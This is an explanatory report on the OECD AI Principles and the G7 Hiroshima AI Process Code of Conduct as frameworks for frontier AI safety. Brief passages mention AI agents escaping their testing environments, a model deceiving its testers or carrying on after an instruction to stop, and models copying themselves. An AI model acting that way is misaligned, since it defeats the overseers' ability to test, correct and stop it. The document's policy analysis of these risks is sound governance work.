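# The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process as frameworks for frontier AI safety

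## What the two frameworks are and how they came about

The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process are the main international frameworks in which governments ask one another and AI companies to make AI safe. The Principles date from 2019, cover all kinds of AI, and form part of a legal act of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of large industrial democracies, began the narrower Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) was spreading fast. Its central product is a Code of Conduct, a list of 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

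Both are soft law, meaning written norms that states or firms agree to follow but that no court or regulator enforces. A government that ignores the Principles breaches no treaty, and a company that ignores the Code breaks no law unless a national law requires the same thing.

Much of the current worry about AI safety concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Neither the Principles nor the Code uses that term. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the Principles, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The Code, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents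 of Achievement*, is narrower. It is for developers of "advanced AI systems", which include the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so deciding which models count as "most advanced" in a given year takes judgement. G7 leaders later adopted the newer vocabulary, referring to "frontier artificial intelligence models" in the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable, resilient growth* (2026).

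### Who belongs, and what each body can decide

The OECD's *Members and partners* lists 38 member countries in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The European Union also takes part in the organisation's work. Each member has an ambassador on the Council, which adopts the OECD's formal acts. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are "Key Partners". They join policy discussions in OECD bodies but are not members, so they have no seat on the Council.

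The Council's powers come from a treaty that twenty governments signed in December 1960. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows the organisation to take decisions that bind its members, make recommendations to them, and enter into agreements with members, other states and international organisations. These powers do not extend to companies, so anything the Council adopts reaches a company only if a government turns it into domestic law or policy.

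OECD decisions and recommendations need the agreement of all members, each of which has one vote. A member can abstain, in which case the act applies only to the others. The need for agreement probably explains some of the soft wording in the AI text, which uses "as appropriate" seven times in its principles and recommendations.

The G7 is much less formal than the OECD. Its members are France, the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". One country holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings and supplies the resources. The Hiroshima Process has therefore already passed from Japan to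 Italy, Canada and France, and the United States takes over in 2027. Each presidency sets its own priorities, so a project can lose priority when the presidency changes.

G7 leaders can instruct their own ministers, and the Hiroshima Process began this way. In their May 2023 communiqué, the leaders "task relevant ministers" to set it up through a working group. Acting as the G7, they cannot instruct a company, because there is no legal body to issue the instructions.

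No OECD or G7 text gave anyone the power to order a company to suspend an AI model, but member governments have their own laws. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, recounts that on 12 June 2026, three days before that year's G7 summit opened, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and that Anthropic shut them down worldwide.

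### The legal status of a Recommendation

The Principles are part of an OECD Recommendation, a formal act of the OECD Council. Unlike a Council Decision, which is legally binding on every member that did not abstain, a Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD describes it as a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it. An Adherent is a government, whether or not it belongs to the OECD, that has formally accepted the Recommendation.

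A Decision creates a legal duty and a Recommendation a political one, but the difference is smaller in practice than it may seem. A Decision binds a member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures, and the OECD has no sanctions for breaching either kind of act. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a policy brief about a quite different set of OECD instruments, attributes their influence entirely to peer pressure, as governments compare performance and see who lags. The main consequence a government faces from the OECD is therefore embarrassment, and this is much the same whether it falls short of a Decision or a Recommendation.

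Peer pressure works only if someone monitors what Adherents do. The Council has instructed its Digital Policy Committee to report on how Adherents are implementing the AI Recommendation no later than five years after its latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. The latest revision was in May 2024, so the next report is due by May 2029. That is a long interval for this technology. Consumer chatbots arrived within the previous one, from 2019 to 2024. The Council can amend the text between reports, and did so in November 2023, when it reworded the definition of an AI system to clarify that it includes generative AI.

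The Recommendation uses different verbs for different groups. The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the Principles. It "calls on" all AI actors, meaning the organisations and people with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, to do the same according to their roles. It invites governments that have not adhered to do so. Only governments can adhere, so a company receives a request from a body it does not belong to and has no procedure for accepting it.

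The Code of Conduct was issued as an attachment to a G7 leaders' statement, which has less legal form than either OECD act. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the Code beside a set of guiding principles for the same developers, and in the statement itself, the G7 leaders (2023) "welcome" both documents. There is no organisation that could have adopted the Code as its own act, and the leaders did not set up a review every five years. Unlike the Recommendation, however, the Code is open to companies, because the G7 wrote that organisations from the private sector, academia, civil society and the public sector may endorse it.

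Governments outside the G7 had no way to sign up at first. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the process, and a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations followed in February 2025. As of March 2026, the Friends Group had 66 countries and regions and the Partners' Community had 38 organisations, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation that belongs to the Partners' Community. Joining either group declares support for the process, but does not show that a government has changed a law or that a company has changed how it tests a model.

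### From Paris to Hiroshima

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka, welcome AI principles that draw on the Recommendation |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders start the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders issue the guiding principles and the Code of Conduct for developers |
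| 3 May 2024 | The OECD Council revises the Principles |
| 7 February 2025 | The OECD opens the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code |
| 28 May 2026 | The OECD launches version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework |

The OECD had worked on AI since 2016 and wrote the Principles at an ordinary pace for an intergovernmental body. In May 2018 its digital committee agreed to form an expert group. The group's more than 50 members, from governments, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it in May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported the first signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru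 and Romania.

Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, and other governments outside it have adhered to the Principles. There are now 47 or 48 adherents. The OECD's overview of the Principles gives 47, but *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (Saudi Gazette, 2025) counted Saudi Arabia among 10 non-member adherents, which with the 38 members makes 48.

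In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. This spread the ideas beyond the Recommendation's Adherents, since the G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. But the leaders did not adhere to the Recommendation itself, so their welcome does not extend the expectation of best efforts to those three governments.

The Hiroshima process moved faster, with a little over five months between the summit and the Code. The May communiqué called for cooperation with the OECD and with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that the OECD hosted and combined with its own AI work in 2024. In September the G7's digital ministers endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI (G7, 2023). The G7 leaders announced the Code in October and, in the same statement, told ministers to finish a wider "Comprehensive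 Policy Framework" by the end of the year (G7, 2023). The ministers agreed it in December. The haste may be one reason why the G7 described the Code as a "living document" and asked organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

### How the two connect

The G7 wrote in the Code that its list of actions is meant "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles", and some of the wording is borrowed from them. The Principles say AI actors should ensure traceability for "datasets, processes and decisions" made during a system's lifecycle, and the Code says developers should seek to enable traceability for the same three things. Both texts also ask that systems not pose "unreasonable" risks. But the Code contains a good deal that the Principles lack, notably a list of specific dangers for developers to test for, so it is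 a detailed supplement to a general text.

The two frameworks are also connected in practice, because the G7 has no staff of its own and turned to the OECD to find out whether organisations were following the Code. In the Code, the G7 governments had promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others. G7 ministers took this up at Trento in March 2024, and at the members' request the working group under Italy's presidency asked the OECD to devise a way to monitor voluntary use of the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot with 20 organisations that summer and opened the Reporting Framework in February 2025.

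Under this mechanism, organisations describe their own practices in answer to set questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes it as a standardised way for organisations to demonstrate their alignment with the Code's 11 actions. Taking part is voluntary. The French Foreign Ministry overstates the mechanism's role when it credits the 2024 G7 summit with a mechanism "to certify AI actors that successfully apply the Code of Conduct". The first round brought 25 reports. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it widened the questionnaire to suit small firms and companies that only deploy AI, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. Many of them are not frontier developers, so the number of reports is by itself weak evidence about frontier safety.

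The OECD wrote the Principles, advised on the Hiroshima Process, runs the reporting under the Code and publishes most of the official analysis of both frameworks. This makes the frameworks harder to judge, because the OECD has an interest in the success of its own instruments, even though its data are often the best available.

### Three questions to keep apart

The two frameworks raise three questions: what governments ask for in them, whether AI developers do it, and whether governments have changed their own policies as a result. Discussions of the frameworks tend to conflate these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

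The OECD's and the G7's requests are the easiest thing to establish, because the texts are public. Close reading shows how specific a request is, whom it addresses and how much discretion the drafters left with phrases like "where feasible", but it cannot show whether anybody complied.

The most direct source on whether developers follow the Code is what they publish about themselves under the Reporting Framework. The OECD has begun a series of analyses of the version 2.0 reports, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and continuing with *Governing agentic AI*, which covers systems that act with some autonomy. Such reports show what a company is willing to state publicly. Interviews and surveys can add why companies take part and what they leave out. Comparison with other commitments also matters, since a developer may test for dangerous capabilities because of its own frontier safety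 framework (a published company policy that links such capabilities to required safeguards) or European rules, and would have done so without the G7. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* starts from recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. Such incidents provide evidence about practice that questionnaires cannot, but a single failure does not show that a company ignored the Code, which calls for testing and mitigation without guaranteeing that they will succeed.

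Whether the frameworks caused governments to change policy is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The strongest evidence is legal wording. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in laws, regulations or guidance, which anyone can check by comparing the texts. But a shared definition falls short of a shared safety requirement. Official monitoring covers more ground but is less precise. The OECD's stocktaking four years after adoption relies on initiatives that countries themselves had reported by May 2023, and the more recent OECD.AI Index scores countries on how far they have implemented the Recommendation. The OECD's 2024 report to its Council concluded that Adherents are implementing it. That may be true, but the Recommendation covers research funding, skills and infrastructure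 as well as safety, and a government that acted because of the Principles looks the same in this kind of data as one that would have written an AI strategy anyway.

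## What the OECD AI Principles and related risk guidance ask for

The five principles fill less than two printed pages of the OECD Recommendation, and the five recommendations to governments add about one more. Most of the OECD's detailed work on AI risk is elsewhere, in definitions, a database of incidents, a template for reporting them, a study of future risks and a long guide for companies. These lack the Recommendation's formal standing but are much more specific, and the guide for companies covers some frontier risks that the Principles do not mention.

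### The five principles

In Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, the OECD calls on all "stakeholders", including people who are only affected by AI systems, to use AI for good ends such as enhancing creativity, reducing inequality and protecting natural environments. The principle contains no criteria that a developer could check a model against.

Under principle 1.2, AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should also have safeguards, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". In May 2024 the OECD widened this passage to cover risks from intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The last category is hard to apply to frontier models because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. In practice,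 the developer's terms of use probably determine which uses count as outside the intended purpose.

Under Principle 1.3, on transparency, AI actors should give people a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do, and tell them when they are dealing with one. They should also explain what led to an output, where this is "feasible and useful", and give anyone harmed by it enough information to challenge it. This seems to be written for someone like a bank customer whose loan application an algorithm has rejected. Test results on whether a model could help somebody build a weapon might count as information about "capabilities and limitations", but the OECD does not ask for them specifically, or ask developers to show anything to a regulator.

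### Safety and accountability in principles 1.4 and 1.5

Principle 1.4 ("Robustness, security and safety") opens with the general standard that AI systems should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" throughout their lifecycle, in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adversity. A company that releases a chatbot can foresee that some people will ask it for help with fraud, so good behaviour with honest users is not enough. But the principle does not define "unreasonable" or offer a method for weighing a risk against a benefit, so a developer and a critic could both accept the standard and disagree about whether a given model meets it.

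The most important safety change of 2024 was the provision that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour". The second condition is broader because it does not depend on harm. A model that deceives its testers, or carries on after an instruction to stop, exhibits undesired behaviour even if nobody is harmed. The clause is therefore broad enough to cover much of what AI safety researchers worry about.

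Principle 1.4 asks for the means to intervene in AI systems but gives no guidance on when to use them. This clause is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The developer cannot override or retire copies running on other people's computers. A strict reader might conclude that such releases conflict with the principle, but the phrase "as appropriate" allows the opposite reading. The principle's final paragraph asks for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression.

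Principle 1.4 says that "AI systems should be" safe and that "mechanisms should" be in place, but it does not specify who should do any of this. Only principle 1.5, on accountability, identifies a responsible party. It makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, depending on their roles and the context. If one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a hospital uses the product, the Recommendation does not settle which of them should install the override. It also does not specify to whom AI actors are accountable or what happens if they fail.

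Principle 1.5 has two more specific requests. One is traceability, so that somebody can later analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The other is risk management, which AI actors should carry out systematically and continuously, from the first phase of a system's lifecycle to the last. The OECD's definition of the lifecycle shows how much this covers:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
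- building a model or adapting an existing one
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- making the system available for use
- operation and monitoring
- retirement

The OECD therefore asks developers to start managing risks well before release. This matters for frontier AI because a model can cause harm inside the company while its developers are still training or testing it. But the request depends on each actor's role, context and "ability to act", and the OECD does not describe what a systematic approach involves. Its list of example risks covers harmful bias, human rights, and labour and intellectual property rights, and mentions safety only as one of the human rights.

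Before 2024, traceability and risk management were part of principle 1.4. The OECD then moved them to the principle on accountability, where it thought they fit better. Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* describes this change and the new override clause. The practical effect is probably small, since the OECD wants readers to take the principles as a whole. But someone who reads only the principle with "safety" in its title will now miss the request for risk management.

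In principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the OECD asks for conduct consistent with the "state of the art", which Menaf takes to mean the most advanced and recently developed methods. If so, the standard rises as better safety techniques appear, and a company that meets it one year can fall below it the next without any change in the text. But nobody has the job of deciding what the state of the art is.

### The recommendations to governments

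The second half of the Recommendation is mostly about helping AI develop. Governments should consider long-term public investment in research (2.1), foster access to data, computing power and other shared resources (2.2), and prepare workers for changes in the labour market (2.4). They should also cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and indicators of progress (2.5).

Recommendation 2.3 comes closest to regulation. Governments should review their rules and adapt them as appropriate, but the stated aim is "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". They should consider controlled environments where developers can test systems, and adopt "outcome-based approaches", which set a goal and leave the method open. The OECD does not recommend that governments license frontier developers, inspect their models or require them to report accidents, though a government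 could do all three consistently with the Principles.

### What the wording leaves out, and the case for it

Four omissions stand out for frontier AI.

- **Catastrophic risks.** Neither the principles nor the recommendations to governments mention biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or people losing control of an AI system. Terms like "security risks" and "undesired behaviour" can include these dangers, but only for a reader who already has them in mind.
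- **Capability thresholds**, meaning levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. The same sentences apply to a spam filter and to the most capable model in the world, and any difference in treatment has to come from words like "context".
- **Testing duties.** Testing appears as a phase in the definition of the lifecycle, and again where governments should consider controlled environments. No principle tells a developer to test a model before release, what to test for, or who should check the results.
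- **Conditions for stopping.** The OECD asks that people be able to decommission a system, and its lifecycle definition places the decision to retire one in the operation and monitoring phase. There is nothing about abandoning a training run or keeping a finished model unreleased.

The OECD defends the Recommendation's general wording by saying it set out to write a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time in a rapidly evolving field". *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 update, adds that because the Principles are non-binding, each country can adapt them to its own circumstances at a manageable pace. The post contrasts the Principles with more prescriptive initiatives and presents them as a response to "tangible" risks in areas like cybersecurity, misuse and privacy. The OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios separately, through horizon scanning for likely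 developments.

Durability is a better reason for leaving numerical limits out of the OECD principles than for leaving out duties. The five principles needed only fairly modest edits after generative AI arrived, while a limit on model size in the 2019 text would almost certainly look outdated by now. But a sentence asking developers to test powerful systems for serious dangers before release would have aged no faster than the sentences on transparency. Its absence may have more to do with the need to get every OECD member to agree than with concern about durability.

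The line between tangible and hypothetical risks has also moved. In a December 2026 post on the OECD's policy blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé discuss escapes from testing environments, which a drafter in 2019 might reasonably have dismissed as hypothetical.

### Defining incidents and hazards

Since 2022 the OECD has been developing shared terms for things that go wrong with AI. The main result is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which OECD staff wrote after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and government delegates deliberated over the definitions for more than 18 months. The basic distinction is between actual harm (an incident) and potential harm (a hazard).

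| Term | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that involves a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of those rights or laws; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
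| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

These definitions suit frontier AI better than the Principles do. Near misses count as hazards. The definitions also cover misuse, intentional or not, and interactions between AI systems, including agents. Harm can also arise before release, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. An agent's escape from its test environment is a hazard if it does no damage but could plausibly have led to harm, and there is an incident if the agent then damages another company's computers.

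Some of the boundaries are odd. Disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a week-long power cut might not qualify on that ground, although it would if it caused deaths. The definitions attach no probability to "plausibly", so people who disagree about how dangerous frontier models are will disagree about which of them present a serious hazard.

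Perset and Aranda wrote the definitions for governments to use and as the basis for the OECD's own database and reporting template. The paper labels the definitions drafts, and using them is voluntary. Each jurisdiction can choose which incidents and hazards to cover and how to define seriousness. That flexibility makes the terms easier to accept, but incident counts become harder to compare because two countries could define "serious AI incident" differently.

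### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD applies the incident and hazard definitions in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public database built from press reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the reports come from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles on the same subject into one event, so a widely covered story is not counted repeatedly. The OECD built an AI system to identify incidents and hazards among these events, and it sorts them by sector, country, severity, type of harm and the kinds of people affected.

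On 5 December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The top entry was about cheating with AI in a South Korean high school exam, which had led to a police investigation. Such cases are worth recording, but the total is a poor guide to frontier safety because exam cheating adds as much to it as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers would.

Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. At AAAI 2026, a large AI research conference, the OECD (2026) team reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events stayed stable, but the monitor's page describes the share as having fallen. Either way, the counts of incidents and of all AI-related events both come from the news, so the share measures what journalists cover. A failure rate would divide incidents by how much people use AI, and the monitor has no figure for that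 use.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more defensibly treats the data as evidence about media coverage. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some are taking up a growing share of attention while others come and go or decline. This helps governments see which harms are reaching the public, but it is less useful for spotting a new danger inside an AI company, because events that a developer keeps to itself never reach the monitor. The monitor places no obligation on companies, and the OECD warns that its contents do not represent the official views of the organisation or its members.

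### A common form for reporting incidents

Letting people report AI incidents directly is one way to reduce dependence on the press. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard set of questions for these reports. Unlike the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, the questions are for describing a particular event.

The OECD team started from four existing resources: the OECD's AI monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, and the AI Incidents Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. These yielded 88 possible criteria, such as the date of an event, the severity of the harm, the economic sector and the type of model. The team kept criteria that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added others that supplied essential details. This gave 29 criteria, of which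 seven are mandatory.

A report must include those seven "mandatory" items, but the framework does not require anyone to file one. Perset and colleagues designed it for governments, national authorities and anyone else to use as a basis for voluntary or compulsory schemes. It complements national reporting rules rather than replacing them. They hoped that countries would agree on common questions before building their own systems, because aligning those systems afterwards would be costly. They also planned to open the monitor to public submissions, which would test the questions in practice.

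Opening incident reporting to everyone has a drawback for frontier AI. A journalist or a user can describe what a system did, but usually only the developer knows how it trained the model, what its internal tests showed and which safeguard failed. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may want further guidelines to get information about causes and mitigations from "specific actors with privileged access". That information would be the most valuable part of a report on an accident at a frontier laboratory. The paper also offers no guidance on how to respond to an incident.

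### Looking ahead to future risks

The OECD's horizon scanning, which it mentions in defence of the Principles, has gone much further into catastrophic risk than the Principles themselves. The OECD held a closed workshop where its staff questioned leading AI technologists about coming developments, as part of an initiative titled "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023).

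*Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), a report from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, identifies ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The risks include increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, concentration of power, and incidents in critical systems. The policy priorities include clearer liability rules, investment in AI safety, adequate risk management procedures and AI "red lines" (limits that developers or systems must not cross).

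The report advises policymakers, and no government has to act on it. It matters mainly as evidence that the general wording of the Principles does not come from ignorance of more extreme risks. Experts working with the OECD listed red lines among their priorities six months after the Council revised the Recommendation without including any. Red lines also raise the harder problem of setting thresholds, since someone has to decide how much risk is too much and how to measure it. The OECD's guidance for companies leaves much of that decision to them.

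### The 2026 due diligence guidance

The most detailed of these documents is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two OECD committees approved in January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here is how a company finds out what harm it might do or be involved in, acts on it, and accounts for what it has done. The guidance applies that process to AI, drawing on the AI Principles and the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of recommendations on responsible business conduct.

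The OECD's risk guidance is for three groups of companies. The first supplies inputs such as data, computing power and money. The second designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems, and includes frontier developers. The third uses AI, in any sector. Most of the guidance's examples concern the second group. Small firms have the same basic responsibility as large ones, but the OECD expects their efforts to be proportionate to their size and to the severity of the harm.

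The guidance is voluntary, but it has a little more force than the Principles because the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises come with National Contact Points, government-backed offices that promote the Guidelines and handle alleged breaches. The OECD suggests that these offices use the AI guidance to inform their decisions. They are not courts, but a person with a grievance against an AI company can take it to them, an option the Recommendation alone does not provide. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point, also announced an online tool, planned for mid-2026, for comparing the guidance with national frameworks.

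The process has six steps, which companies should repeat and run side by side.

The first step is to build responsibility into policies and management. A company commits to the AI Principles, makes senior managers and the board responsible for AI risk, and sets up ways to monitor incidents and hear from whistleblowers. It also sets "risk-tolerance thresholds" to sort risks into low, medium and high, and to trigger closer examination. This brings the OECD guidance closer to companies' frontier safety frameworks, which use capability thresholds. But the OECD lets each company choose its own levels and does not suggest where a frontier developer should set them.

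Step 2 is to identify and assess harms. The company first surveys its AI systems broadly, then examines the most worrying ones more closely. The OECD names a catastrophic risk at this step. Its examples of potentially high-risk uses, drawn from other frameworks including the Hiroshima Code, begin with uses that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also tells developers to consider dangers that arise before deployment, such as theft of the model and misuse from internal use, and notes that two systems that are harmless separately may become harmful when they interact.

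The company then works out its own part in any harm, because a company that causes or contributes to harm has to do more than one with only a business link to it. In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells software for monitoring workers. It contributes to harm if it sells the software without adequate safeguards to an employer with a record of union-busting, but not if a university obtains the software for a study and then unforeseeably uses it to monitor its own staff.

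Finally, the company ranks the risks by likelihood and severity, where severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. For frontier AI, likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that many emerging AI risks have little historical evidence behind them, and that behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour after release. They want policymakers to do more to make society resilient to harms that nobody can forecast. The OECD expects developers to monitor both rare, severe risks and common, milder ones, but the company still decides which are most significant.

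Step 3, which is to stop, prevent and reduce harm, is the most useful for frontier safety. The OECD's examples include red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), securing model weights, detecting insider threats, and being able to deactivate a system quickly. A developer can release a model gradually as evidence about its risks emerges, and should prepare a response plan beforehand that sets out who can decide what. If the developer is not confident that it can train a safe model at the planned scale, it could consider training a smaller or weaker one first.

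The guidance also has a condition for stopping, which the Principles lack. Where significant harms are imminent, or severe ones are already occurring, "it is important to cease development and deployment" responsibly until the company can manage the risks. There should be a high bar for bringing back a suspended model that has shown it can do harm, and if no reliable fix exists, the company should consider alternatives such as decommissioning it. The weakness of this condition is that by the time a catastrophe is imminent, stopping development may be too late, particularly if others already have copies of the model. A capability threshold can halt work because of what a model is able to do, before anybody is in danger.

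The examples in every step are optional, and the OECD does not present them as a checklist. It describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement", not of perfection. It also calls its approach "risk-agnostic", which is meant to keep the guidance "evergreen". The same argument was made for the wording of the Principles. OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger text, found the guidance useful but was disappointed that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". That criticism is a little too sweeping, because step 2 lists high-risk uses. But it is partly fair, because a company can follow the whole process without examining a particular danger if it does not consider that danger a priority.

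The fourth step is to track whether the measures work. Companies should monitor how their systems perform, use internal or outside reviews to check whether they are meeting their own commitments, and look for risks they missed earlier. They should also document incidents and share information about them with governments, researchers and affected communities.

**Step 5, communication,** goes well beyond principle 1.3. Companies should publish their criteria for ranking risks, the most significant risks they found, what they did about them, and details of their evaluations, including red teaming. Developers should also publish information on incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, particularly for general-purpose AI. All of this is subject to "due regard" for commercial confidentiality and security, which gives a reluctant company a lot of room to withhold information.

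**Step 6 is remediation.** A company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to restore the people affected to the position they would otherwise have been in. This may involve compensation, medical care, an apology or shutting the system down. The OECD considers remediation one of the subjects that other frameworks cover less fully. It begins each step with a list of related provisions in those frameworks, and the list for this step has no entry for the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

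## What the Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* names several dangers that the OECD Principles leave out, including weapons development, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. It also asks developers to bring in outside testers, protect their models from theft and publish test results. The Code is part of the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which G7 digital ministers endorsed on 1 December 2023.

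### The rest of the package

The G7 (2023) listed four elements in the framework: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, the Code, and "project-based cooperation".

OECD staff wrote the OECD report with input from the G7 governments. It identified the risks and opportunities that those governments could treat as shared priorities. The ministers later said it had contributed to their discussions of the principles and the Code.

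The guiding principles come in two versions. The G7 issued the first, for developers, alongside the Code in October 2023. It has the same 11 headings as the Code but much less detail, so a developer that follows the Code has little reason to consult it. In December, G7 ministers issued the second, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It extends the 11 principles to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", though the ministers accepted that only developers can apply some of them. They also added a twelfth principle, on responsible use. Under it, AI actors should improve their own and others' understanding of AI, and the ministers encourage them to share information about emerging risks.

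The G7 ministers wrote in the framework that users of open-source advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant principles. This makes sense, because the developer cannot control downloaded copies. But the principles are so general that they give someone running a downloaded model little guidance.

Project-based cooperation has the least to do with frontier safety, since none of the projects the G7 ministers named was about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The main project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and others set out to test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers hoped such projects would help evaluate ways of tracing and labelling AI-generated content. They also listed joint initiatives between G7 members, such as a US-EU arrangement on AI research and a US-UK-Canada partnership on AI for development.

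Developers had had barely a month to apply the Code when the ministers called the package "the first successful international framework" of its kind, so that description was premature.

### The 11 actions

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), Habuka and Socol de la Osa, legal scholars at Kyoto and Hitotsubashi universities, sort the Code's actions into three groups.

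| Group | Action | What developers should do, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and governance | 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment |
| | 2 | Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release |
| | 5 | Write, apply and publish governance and risk management policies |
| | 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders |
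| | 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
| | 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Stakeholder engagement | 3 | Publish systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses |
| | 4 | Share safety information and report incidents |
| Ethical and societal considerations | 8 | Prioritise research and investment that reduce risks |
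| | 9 | Prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| | 10 | Help develop and adopt international technical standards |

For frontier safety, Actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 matter most. Under Action 5, which supports them, a company should publish its policies for assessing and reducing risks, update them regularly and train its staff to follow them. A frontier safety framework would fit that description, but so would a much vaguer document, because the G7 did not ask for capability thresholds.

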